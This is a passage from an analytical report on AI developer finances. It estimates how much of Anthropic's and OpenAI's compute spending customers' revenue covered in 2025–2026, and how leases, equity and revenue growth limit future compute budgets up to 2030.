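| – free use, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| – training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| All other costs | about 0.9 | 8.03 |
| Operating loss | about 2.1 | 0.69 |

The other costs include salaries and the fees that cloud companies charge for reselling Claude. Subtracting them from revenue leaves about $8.3 billion, which would pay 92% of the compute bill. The same calculation gives about 10% for the first half of 2025. There is a shorter way to get the figure:

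share of compute that customers covered = 1 − operating loss / compute bill

This rule applies customer revenue to all other costs first and counts only the remainder towards compute. Spreading revenue evenly over all costs would give 96%. The stricter rule suits the question better because a developer that lost its investors would probably cut research compute before it stopped paying its staff.

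For every $100 that customers paid, Anthropic spent about $104: $15 on computing for those customers, $4 on free use, $36 on research computing and $49 on everything else. Even if the whole $4 shortfall is counted against research computing, customers' payments covered 88% of that budget, which was about five times what it had been a year earlier.

OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's gross margin would fall to 55.5% if half of its research and development spending counted as a cost of sales. This implies that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development, including staff, in the half-year. Customer revenue left after all other costs covered about 93% of that.

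Anthropic could cover its operating loss without spending investors' capital. According to Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, it earned more than $1 billion of interest on its cash in those six months, while its operating loss was $693 million. Investors still paid for the shortfall indirectly, because the interest was earned on money they had already provided.

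Sales through cloud companies raise Anthropic's reported revenue without changing the 92%. These sales brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half, Hindustan Times reports, and Anthropic counts the reseller's fee in both its revenue and its costs. If it left out the fee, both would fall by the same amount, and revenue per dollar of compute would drop from $1.82 to about $1.50.

### A profit, then a loss

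In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Revenue fell about $0.7 billion short of covering the $5.3 billion in expenses other than compute, so investors paid for that shortfall and all of the year's compute.

| Period | Revenue | Compute | Operating result | Share of compute that customers covered |
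|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | −$8.1 billion | none |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion | 51% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 118% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion | 94% |

The compute figures for the first two quarters are calculated from the half-year total and the $2.08 of revenue Anthropic earned per dollar spent on compute in the second quarter. From the start of 2025 to September 2026, Anthropic spent $26.1 billion on compute, and customers covered about 64% of it.

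Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was $9.86 billion, up about $4.3 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, and revenue per compute dollar fell to $1.72. The Business Times wrote that Anthropic incurred "an additional US$5 billion in computing costs" that quarter. That figure is neither the increase nor the total, but the part of the bill that Anthropic bought through short-term commitments, according to ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

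Anthropic bought about half of the quarter's compute at short notice, at prices it describes as significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts. Dylan Patel's figures suggest that such capacity costs about two and a half times as much. At that ratio, the same computers would have cost $2 billion under long-term contracts, and the $567 million loss would have been a profit of about $2.4 billion. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near future.

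Anthropic blamed its return to a loss mainly on this compute, but it also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. The charges were larger than the $1.5 billion fall in its operating result. Without them, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, and customers would have covered 115% of its compute.

The effect of the expensive compute is clearer in the adjusted figures, which exclude share-based pay and the donations. Adjusted operating income rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion but fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. Revenue from customers still covered the cost of the research.

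### Three reasons to distrust the margin

Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs. That figure depends on how the company divides the cost of its chips, which it runs as one pool for training, research and customers. Anthropic has not disclosed how it divides that cost. Patel estimates that leading developers use 40% of their compute for serving. If Anthropic had used that share, instead of 27% or less, its margin would have been 78%. The cost of chips kept available for busy hours is particularly hard to divide. If researchers use them at night, Anthropic can reasonably count part of their cost as research, which makes serving look cheaper.

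The 92% figure is more reliable because it includes all compute spending. Reclassifying $1 billion of that spending from research to serving changes the margin but not the operating loss.

A shortage of computing also improves the margin. Anthropic's customers have wanted more computing than it can supply, so it can keep its chips busy and has little reason to discount. If its chips had been only two-thirds as busy, the same sales would have needed one and a half times the capacity. Serving would have cost $3.6 billion instead of $2.4 billion, and the margin would again have been about 78%. Once Anthropic has enough capacity, it may look less profitable even though it serves its customers better. In the third quarter, however, the shortage reduced the margin because Anthropic had to buy computing at short notice.

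Pay in shares makes the accounts harder to read. Anthropic's employees received $2.2 billion in shares in the first half of 2026, OnlyCFO reports. The operating loss includes this cost, although it used no cash. Excluding it turns the loss into a profit of about $1.5 billion and raises the proportion of compute costs covered by customers from 92% to 117%. But existing shareholders bear the cost, because each new share reduces their part of the company. Paying staff in shares is in effect raising money from the owners and spending it on salaries.

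Anthropic's finances look better when measured by cash flow, for the same reason. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, $4.6 billion more than its operating result. Shares account for $2.2 billion of the difference, interest for more than $1 billion, and other non-cash costs and the timing of payments for the rest. After $482 million of capital spending, $3.4 billion remained.

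Some of Anthropic's revenue may not last. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. OnlyCFO says most of this usage came from companies training their own models on Claude's output. If so, competitors helped pay for Anthropic's research while using Claude's output to catch up. The revenue Anthropic would lose by enforcing its rules exceeds its $1.26 billion operating loss for those nine months, though enforcement would also free computers for other customers.

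### When the company's own agents do the research

Anthropic uses test-time compute for its own work. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Writing that code is inference, but Tom's Hardware counts internal use with training and research in the $5.93 billion.

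A rising research bill may therefore come from larger training runs, more experiments or more agents writing code, and the accounts don't separate them. A team that relies on agents has to pay for their tokens for as long as it works, whereas spending on a training run stops when the run ends. Part of the development cost has become a running cost, which the developer pays before it has anything new to sell.

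Anthropic gets this computing at cost. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent serving customers, so an outside company paying the average customer's price would have spent nearly $7 billion on computing that cost Anthropic $1 billion for its own agents. A developer that leads in coding models can do research with agents far more cheaply than a rival that has to rent them. The comparison is rough, because the $6.80 includes subscriptions and the fees that resellers keep.

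Customers paid for research through the margin on what they bought. Anthropic also gave up some sales to do research, because when computers are scarce, a chip that runs its own agents can't serve a waiting customer. Its accounts record the chip's rent but not the lost sales.

### OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025

OpenAI's customers covered far less. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zitron published the figures from OpenAI's audited accounts and that the *Financial Times* reported the same totals.

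| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 33.98 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

In 2025, OpenAI's costs other than research and development were $14.8 billion, $1.7 billion more than its revenue. Investors therefore paid for all of its research and part of its other costs. The same was true in 2024, when costs other than research exceeded revenue by about $1 billion.

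Much of this is due to free users, whom OpenAI spent about $4 billion serving in 2025. Without that cost, and with the same sales, it would have had about $2.3 billion left for research, or 12% of what it spent on research. OpenAI can't simply drop these users, since some of them later subscribe and it now shows them advertisements. The number of paying customers has grown to about 100 million, only 8.5% of weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

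OpenAI's audited cost of revenue is $1.3 billion lower than the 33% gross margin in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) implies, possibly because it leaves out some of the computing for free users. The operating loss is the same whether that computing is counted in cost of revenue or in another operating expense.

Zitron also reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its computing suppliers, $17.2 billion in 2025. OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of this as research and development, $6.05 billion as cost of revenue and about $0.57 billion under other headings. Zitron thinks the research and development payments were mostly for training models. If they were entirely for computing, OpenAI spent more on research compute that year than the $8.3 billion Epoch AI had estimated.

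The method that gave 92% for Anthropic counts customers as covering only the part of the compute bill that exceeds the company's loss, which was $20.9 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, which may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales. OpenAI also rented computers from other companies, so its full compute bill was probably higher. Even if the bill was $25 billion, customers would have covered only 16% of it.

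Some of OpenAI's revenue came from companies with a stake in it. In 2025, SoftBank paid it $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million, together 9% of its revenue. Both count as customers if these were ordinary purchases, but their spending is weaker evidence of demand because shareholders have a reason to buy that other customers lack.

### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's revenue rose by about half between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Revenue grew by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, though the loss fell as a share of revenue, from 150% to 109%.

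Jin compares this loss with Anthropic's $567 million, but OpenAI's $10.9 billion excludes pay in shares, while Anthropic's figure includes it. With pay in shares included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in the quarter, according to Xataka's *OpenAI va camino de gastar 45.000 millones de dólares este año* (2026). On the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion while Anthropic made $2.5 billion. The gap between the companies is about $13 billion a quarter on either measure, which is more than OpenAI's revenue.

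Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that the companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so Anthropic's $7 billion lead over OpenAI in sales is approximate. The difference in their losses is more reliable because a reseller's fee counted in both revenue and costs doesn't affect the loss.

OpenAI is on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, according to Reuters (2026), citing The Information. In February it had expected this cash burn to be $25 billion. It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to IT之家's *比最初预测高 80%！OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026). That leaves about $41 billion for the other three quarters, or nearly $14 billion each.

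OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026. If customers pay in the year OpenAI records the revenue, it will spend about $80 billion in cash, with customers supplying 44% and investors the rest. By the same calculation, customers supplied 62% in 2025, when OpenAI spent $8 billion more cash than it took in. Customers' share of cash spending would therefore fall in 2026, although their share of operating costs rose from 38% in 2025 to 43% in the third quarter of 2026.

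The two measures disagree mainly because the 2025 cash figure makes OpenAI's finances look unusually good. Its operating loss that year was $20.9 billion, about $13 billion more than its cash burn. Pay in shares explains some of the difference. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year, and a supplier that waits for payment is in effect lending to the developer.

Not all of the $45 billion in cash burn pays for better models. IT之家 attributes the burn mainly to compute contracts and hardware development, and OpenAI is designing its own AI chip and a consumer device. These projects may lower its serving costs or bring in new sales, but they make cash burn a poor measure of research spending.

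### Two smaller developers

Epoch AI compared Anthropic's spending with that of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the accounts the two published for their Hong Kong listings. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports about 2025 that appeared before the company published its own accounts.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
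|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research and development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included above | 86 | 48 |

MiniMax's revenue covered 17% of its expenses and Z.ai's covered 9%. Both companies spent more on staff and other non-compute costs than they earned, so investors paid for all of their compute, as they did at Anthropic that year. Inference cost Z.ai only a third of its revenue, but the company spent 20 times as much on research compute and had far too few customers for the margin on their usage to cover much of it.

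Anthropic's prospectus shows that customers covered none of its 2025 compute, while the second-hand figures in the Anthropic column put the share at about 24%. Epoch AI started from a projected loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a measure that often also excludes pay in shares. The prospectus gives an operating loss of about $8.1 billion. Epoch AI had warned that its figures for Anthropic were somewhat speculative. OpenAI's 2026 results also come from press reports, so they could change by a similar amount when it publishes accounts.

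### Revenue as a reason to invest

When customers' payments don't cover a developer's spending, they can still help it raise money, and some contracts tie financing terms to the developer's results. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and promised $20 billion more if the company meets performance targets, Hindustan Times reports. The interest rate on Broadcom's convertible notes rises if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets. Under such terms, customers' payments support research both directly and by keeping credit available or cheap.

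Investors expect a return on this money, and that return can cost far more than interest. If an investor lends $100 through a note that converts into shares at a fixed price, and the share price triples, the note is worth $300 and the company records a $200 loss although it has paid nothing. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and CNN Chile attributes $94.3 billion of it to the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

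The $104 billion reflects what early investors received for funding research, and is a poor measure of what that research cost. Customers had covered little of Anthropic's research before 2026, and the investors who funded it received a claim on the company that grew with its revenue. Other shareholders bear the cost of that claim, because they own a smaller part of the company once the notes convert. thezvi treats the notes as effectively shares already, and considers Anthropic profitable for the purposes that matter most.

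From the second quarter on, Anthropic paid for nearly all of its research with revenue, and it still holds most of the capital it has raised.

OpenAI depends much more directly than Anthropic on investors' confidence. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, about 40 times its run-rate revenue at the end of 2025. By September its run-rate revenue had reached about $50 billion, and it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Xataka, citing the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI later lowered the target to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, or 25 times run-rate revenue, and had raised about $11 billion by early November.

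OpenAI's revenue had grown about two and a half times in nine months, yet investors offered less money and put a lower value on each dollar of sales. Some doubted the price because of how much OpenAI spends each month. A general fall in technology shares and Anthropic's stock-market listing also reduced demand. OpenAI held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, so it has time. But it has no credit rating from the main agencies, which makes borrowing more expensive, and it has postponed its own listing to the first half of 2027. Several investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI may have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves quickly.

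## How large a compute budget can now be financed

Before OpenAI and Anthropic had much revenue, forecasters treated the financing of AI scaling as a question of whether someone would pay the projected price of the next training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. Their summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), projected that training the largest models would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

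Epoch AI found in 2024 that by 2030 developers could probably train a model as far beyond GPT-4 in scale as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. Whether they did so would depend on their willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

Costs have since grown faster than the 2024 estimate of 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Training compute is growing fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.49-fold, which implies a similar growth in costs of about 3.4-fold. If the largest model costs $1 billion to train in 2027, the largest in 2030 would cost $14 billion at 2.4-fold annual growth and $43 billion at 3.5-fold.

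These prices cover only the part of the chips' life that a training run uses, and the whole machine costs far more. Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, need 9 gigawatts of power and cost $200 billion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, found that frontier training runs had settled at around two months. If the chips last five years, one such run uses a thirtieth of their life, or about $7 billion of the $200 billion. An investor who considered only that run would have had good reason not to fund the machine.

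### The budget as a sum

Developers now pay for a pool of computers that serves customers as well as training models. The most a company can spend on that pool in a year is

compute budget = revenue − other costs + new equity + new borrowing

Other costs are all costs except compute, such as salaries and marketing. New equity is money raised by selling shares. A company can also spend what it has left from earlier share sales. Borrowing includes leases, in which someone else buys the chips and the developer pays rent.

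Growing use has raised every term on the right side of the equation except the costs. Anthropic's revenue fell $0.7 billion short of its other costs in 2025, but exceeded them by $9.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $37 billion. Its compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $40 billion a year by that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

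Revenue also affects how much a company can raise by selling shares. OpenAI's autumn 2026 funding round valued it at about 25 times its run-rate revenue, so selling 2% of the company at that valuation would raise about as much as half a year of sales. The multiple can fall, though. It was about 34 in March, based on the $25 billion of run-rate revenue OpenAI had passed by February.

### Borrowing against usage

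Leases let a developer use computers that it could not afford to buy. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion upfront and $0.9 billion a year to run. A lender who provides the $38 billion wants it back with interest. The size of the loan that a fixed yearly payment can repay is

loan = yearly payment × (1 − (1 + i)^−n) / i

where i is the interest rate and n the number of years. At 5.75% over five years, a payment of $1 billion a year repays $4.2 billion. Repaying $38 billion therefore takes about $9 billion a year. With running costs, the total is close to the bottom of the $10 billion to $15 billion a year that Dylan Patel gives for a gigawatt of compute.

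On the same terms, the $200 billion supercomputer would cost about $47 billion a year, or 13% of the $350 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects in 2030. Customers would pay for five years of answers, experiments and training runs on the machine, so no single model would have to earn back the full $200 billion.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders provided for Anthropic's computers. The company announced the plan in November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, through a special purpose vehicle like the one in the $63 billion deal of October 2026. The investment firm Apollo led a group of lenders who took on different amounts of risk:

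| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's support |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's support |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, with no support |

The B lenders get 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders for accepting the risk that Anthropic might fail. Epoch AI treats that difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the A2 lenders are also repaid sooner, which could explain part of the gap.

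The interest rate has little effect on how much a developer can borrow. Paying $1 billion a year for five years repays $3.9 billion at 8.5%, only 7% less than at 5.75%. How much lenders believe the developer can pay each year matters much more, and they judge that mainly from usage. By the formula, repaying the $34.5 billion takes about $8 billion a year, nearly all of Anthropic's run-rate revenue when it announced the plan. Lenders were counting on revenue growth, with the chips and Broadcom as protection if revenue didn't grow enough.

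A company without much usage can't offer lenders repayment from its revenue. The Chinese developer Z.ai earned only 9% of what it spent in the first half of 2025. A lender would have to rely on the resale value of the chips or on a richer company's guarantee, so Z.ai has to raise most of its money by selling shares.

Supplier guarantees have limits too. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone describe the $35 billion deal as the first of a series to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028, for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI. At $38 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would require about $760 billion of equipment and buildings. Broadcom's exposure on the first deal is up to $29 billion for a little over a gigawatt, so the same support for 20 gigawatts would put nearly $580 billion at risk. If the series reaches that size, lenders will probably have to rely more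 on developers' own revenue than in the first deal.

### How much of the budget one run can take

A training run that used all of a company's computers for two months would take a sixth of its yearly compute budget. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Such a run would therefore cost OpenAI about $8.3 billion, but the company would have to stop serving customers during it.

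Actual runs are much smaller. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it is running. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working capacity at the end of 2025, so such a run would occupy between a sixth and a quarter of its computers. A two-month run would use 3% to 4% of OpenAI's compute for the year, or $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion out of $50 billion. This is close to the share of about 5% implied by the earlier estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, which was roughly half of its total in 2025.

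The best split between training and serving depends on how well one replaces the other. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that spends 100 units of compute on inference and 1 on training. If ten times the training lets the model give equally good answers with a tenth of the inference, the developer can spend 10 on each and cut the total from 101 to 20. In general, if a tenfold increase in training compute divides the inference needed by 10^s, the cheapest split is

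training = s × inference

Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of the trade-off implies that s is about 1.4, so training would take 58% of the budget, close to the 60–40 split that Patel describes. The rule holds only while more training keeps reducing the inference a developer needs. While it holds, heavier use is a reason to spend more on training too, because each improvement in the model saves computing on more answers.

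It has also become harder to say what counts as a single run. Pre-training has a clear start and end, but reinforcement learning consists largely of generating practice attempts, which can be spread across many separate machines. *AI in 2030* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, started with tens of millions of tokens of human-made material for its R1 model and generated trillions more in training. A developer can continue reinforcement learning after a release and sell the result as an update, as OpenAI may have done between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Experiments take up most of the remaining research compute. A developer short of money can therefore run fewer experiments or a shorter round of reinforcement learning, whereas in the older picture it had to pay for the next big run or abandon it.

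### OpenAI's forecast to 2030

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, a company presentation forecasts $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, rising from $36 billion in the first year to $350 billion in the last. OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure and $262 billion on everything else, for a total of $1,118 billion. Outside money has to cover the $278 billion that revenue doesn't, about a quarter of total spending.

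The gap is the difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to revenue. The table keeps spending unchanged and lowers revenue by 20% and 40%. Its last column applies customers' money to other costs before compute.

| Revenue, 2026–2030 | Gap | Share of spending that outside money covers | Share of compute that customers cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $840 billion (forecast) | $278 billion | 25% | 68% |
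| $672 billion (20% lower) | $446 billion | 40% | 48% |
| $504 billion (40% lower) | $614 billion | 55% | 28% |

A 20% shortfall in revenue would increase OpenAI's need for outside money by 60%. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion, its largest round up to then. It would need the equivalent of 2.3 such rounds to meet its forecast, 3.7 if revenue were 20% lower, and 5 if revenue were 40% lower.

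If revenue fell that far short, OpenAI would cut its spending. In February it expected to spend $665 billion on compute by 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training, The Decoder reported. If the newer plan has the same split, training takes about $566 billion and serving $290 billion. If customers used 20% less, OpenAI could save up to $58 billion on serving. To keep the gap at $278 billion, it would have to cut another $110 billion from training, or 19% of the training budget. With 40% less use, it would have to cut training by 39%. If revenue fell because of lower prices while usage stayed the same, serving would cost the same and the whole cut would have to come from training.

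Cuts to training would set OpenAI back by several months. It planned to double its training spending from $32 billion in 2026 to about $65 billion in 2027. At that pace, spending 19% less would put it about four months behind its plan, and spending 39% less would put it eight or nine months behind. Both delays are longer than the gap of about three months between the best open-weight model and the leaders.

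The timing of its spending gives OpenAI more room to adjust. It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, on revenue of $35 billion and $105 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). That implies spending of $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027, together about a fifth of the five-year total. If the total still holds, the other four-fifths falls in 2028 or later. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so OpenAI has probably not yet ordered much of what it will need in 2029 and 2030. However, its contracts with suppliers set minimum payments, and it has not published how much of the later spending they commit it to.

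OpenAI's plans have changed a great deal already. Altman said in 2025 that the company had made $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments, and by February 2026 it was telling investors that compute could cost about $600 billion by 2030, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* reports. The July figure was $856 billion. Part of the movement may come from differences in what the figures include, as Stan warns. The need for outside money has moved even more. The table adds up each forecast for the same five years:

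| Date of OpenAI's forecast | Cash flow, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +$14 billion |
| Autumn 2025 | −$69 billion |
| February 2026 | −$179 billion |
| May 2026 | −$305 billion |
| July 2026 | −$278 billion |

HSBC's forecast was closer than OpenAI's. In November 2025 the bank projected a $207 billion funding shortfall by 2030 (Fortune, 2025), about three times the gap implied by OpenAI's own forecast. The gap fell between May and July even as the compute bill rose, which Stan attributes to partners paying for much of the construction. This shifts part of the budget from new equity to borrowing, which OpenAI then has to repay as rent.

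The latest forecast also shows that OpenAI plans to spend its extra revenue. In February it expected to take in $92 billion over 2026 and 2027 and burn $82 billion. It now expects to take in $140 billion and burn $85 billion. Expected revenue has risen by $48 billion and planned spending by $51 billion.

### Companies that pay from other businesses

Google can cover its AI spending with money from search advertising and cloud computing, so it doesn't need customers for its Gemini models to do so. Epoch AI estimates that its AI lab, Google DeepMind, had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, compared with about 1.7 million for OpenAI. Google as a whole owned far more, about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but about half of that went to its cloud business and some of the rest to uses such as recommending videos.

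Meta owned about a tenth of the world total, more than OpenAI rented from all its suppliers. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest around half of Meta's share ran the recommendation systems behind its feeds and advertisements. Those systems earn money whether or not Meta's language models do, and they can probably use some of the chips freed up if the models disappoint.

But AI spending is outgrowing these other businesses as well. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow grew about 23% a year. On those trends, combined spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already passed its cash flow, Amazon's was doing so, and Alphabet's, Meta's and Microsoft's would follow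 in early 2027, late 2027 and 2028 respectively. Choosing a different starting date for the trends moves the combined crossing by a quarter or so in either direction.

If both trends continued for a year after the crossing, spending would be 1.38 times cash flow, and the five companies would need outside money for 28% of it, slightly more than the quarter OpenAI expects to need over five years. After two years the share would be 48%. Some of the companies have already started raising outside money. According to The Decoder, Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds. Amazon's free cash flow, the amount left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

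All five are still profitable, and their profits are rising, partly because their accounts spread the cost of a data centre over many years. They can borrow on the strength of businesses that lenders have watched for decades, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can do. Financial pressure on them would still affect AI developers, because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle build many of the computers that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. If those four slowed their spending, the part of both developers' budgets that comes from borrowing would shrink.

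### Revenue growth or investors' patience

Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion before most of the company's revenue had arrived, and suppliers guaranteed much of the debt because they wanted to sell more chips. On this view, a developer can finance about as much compute as lenders and suppliers believe it can pay for, given its sales growth.

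Revenue has been growing quickly enough to finance larger compute budgets. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They suggest that this may be a temporary surge, caused by coding agents becoming good enough for much more work around the end of 2025. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, and then about threefold in 2024. If growth slowed in the same way, the compute that developers could finance would grow more slowly too. Understanding AI draws the same conclusion about Anthropic's ability to pay for its commitments.

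Growth also can't continue at this pace indefinitely. If AI revenue tripled every year, it would be as large as today's world economy in about six years, as You and Bye point out without forecasting it. The supply of AI compute may limit growth sooner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending each year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

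The evidence that investors' patience is the limit comes mostly from OpenAI, which had to scale back its autumn funding round even though its revenue was growing quickly. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) links the cut to growing doubts about the sustainability of AI infrastructure spending. By mid-November OpenAI had raised $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That would cover four months of cash burn at the 2026 rate.

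Investors were still willing to fund AI. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion the same month, and OpenAI's lower valuation was 47% above its March level. Dina reports that one investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that "they do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". The obvious difference is how much of their compute customers pay for. Anthropic's customers covered 94% of its compute in the third quarter, while OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was larger than its revenue. So investors seem to consider revenue less other costs, the first part of the budget sum, and not only revenue growth.

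Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have cut its compute for lack of money in 2026. Anthropic ran short of compute because it had ordered too little, and OpenAI spent far more than it had planned. OpenAI is more likely to reach a financial limit first. It held more than $100 billion at the end of September and has been burning about $14 billion a quarter, so it should start 2027 with roughly $90 billion plus whatever it raises. If its 2027 revenue doubled to $70 billion instead of tripling, and it still spent $145 billion, it would burn $75 billion and enter 2028 with only about $15 billion before any new funding.
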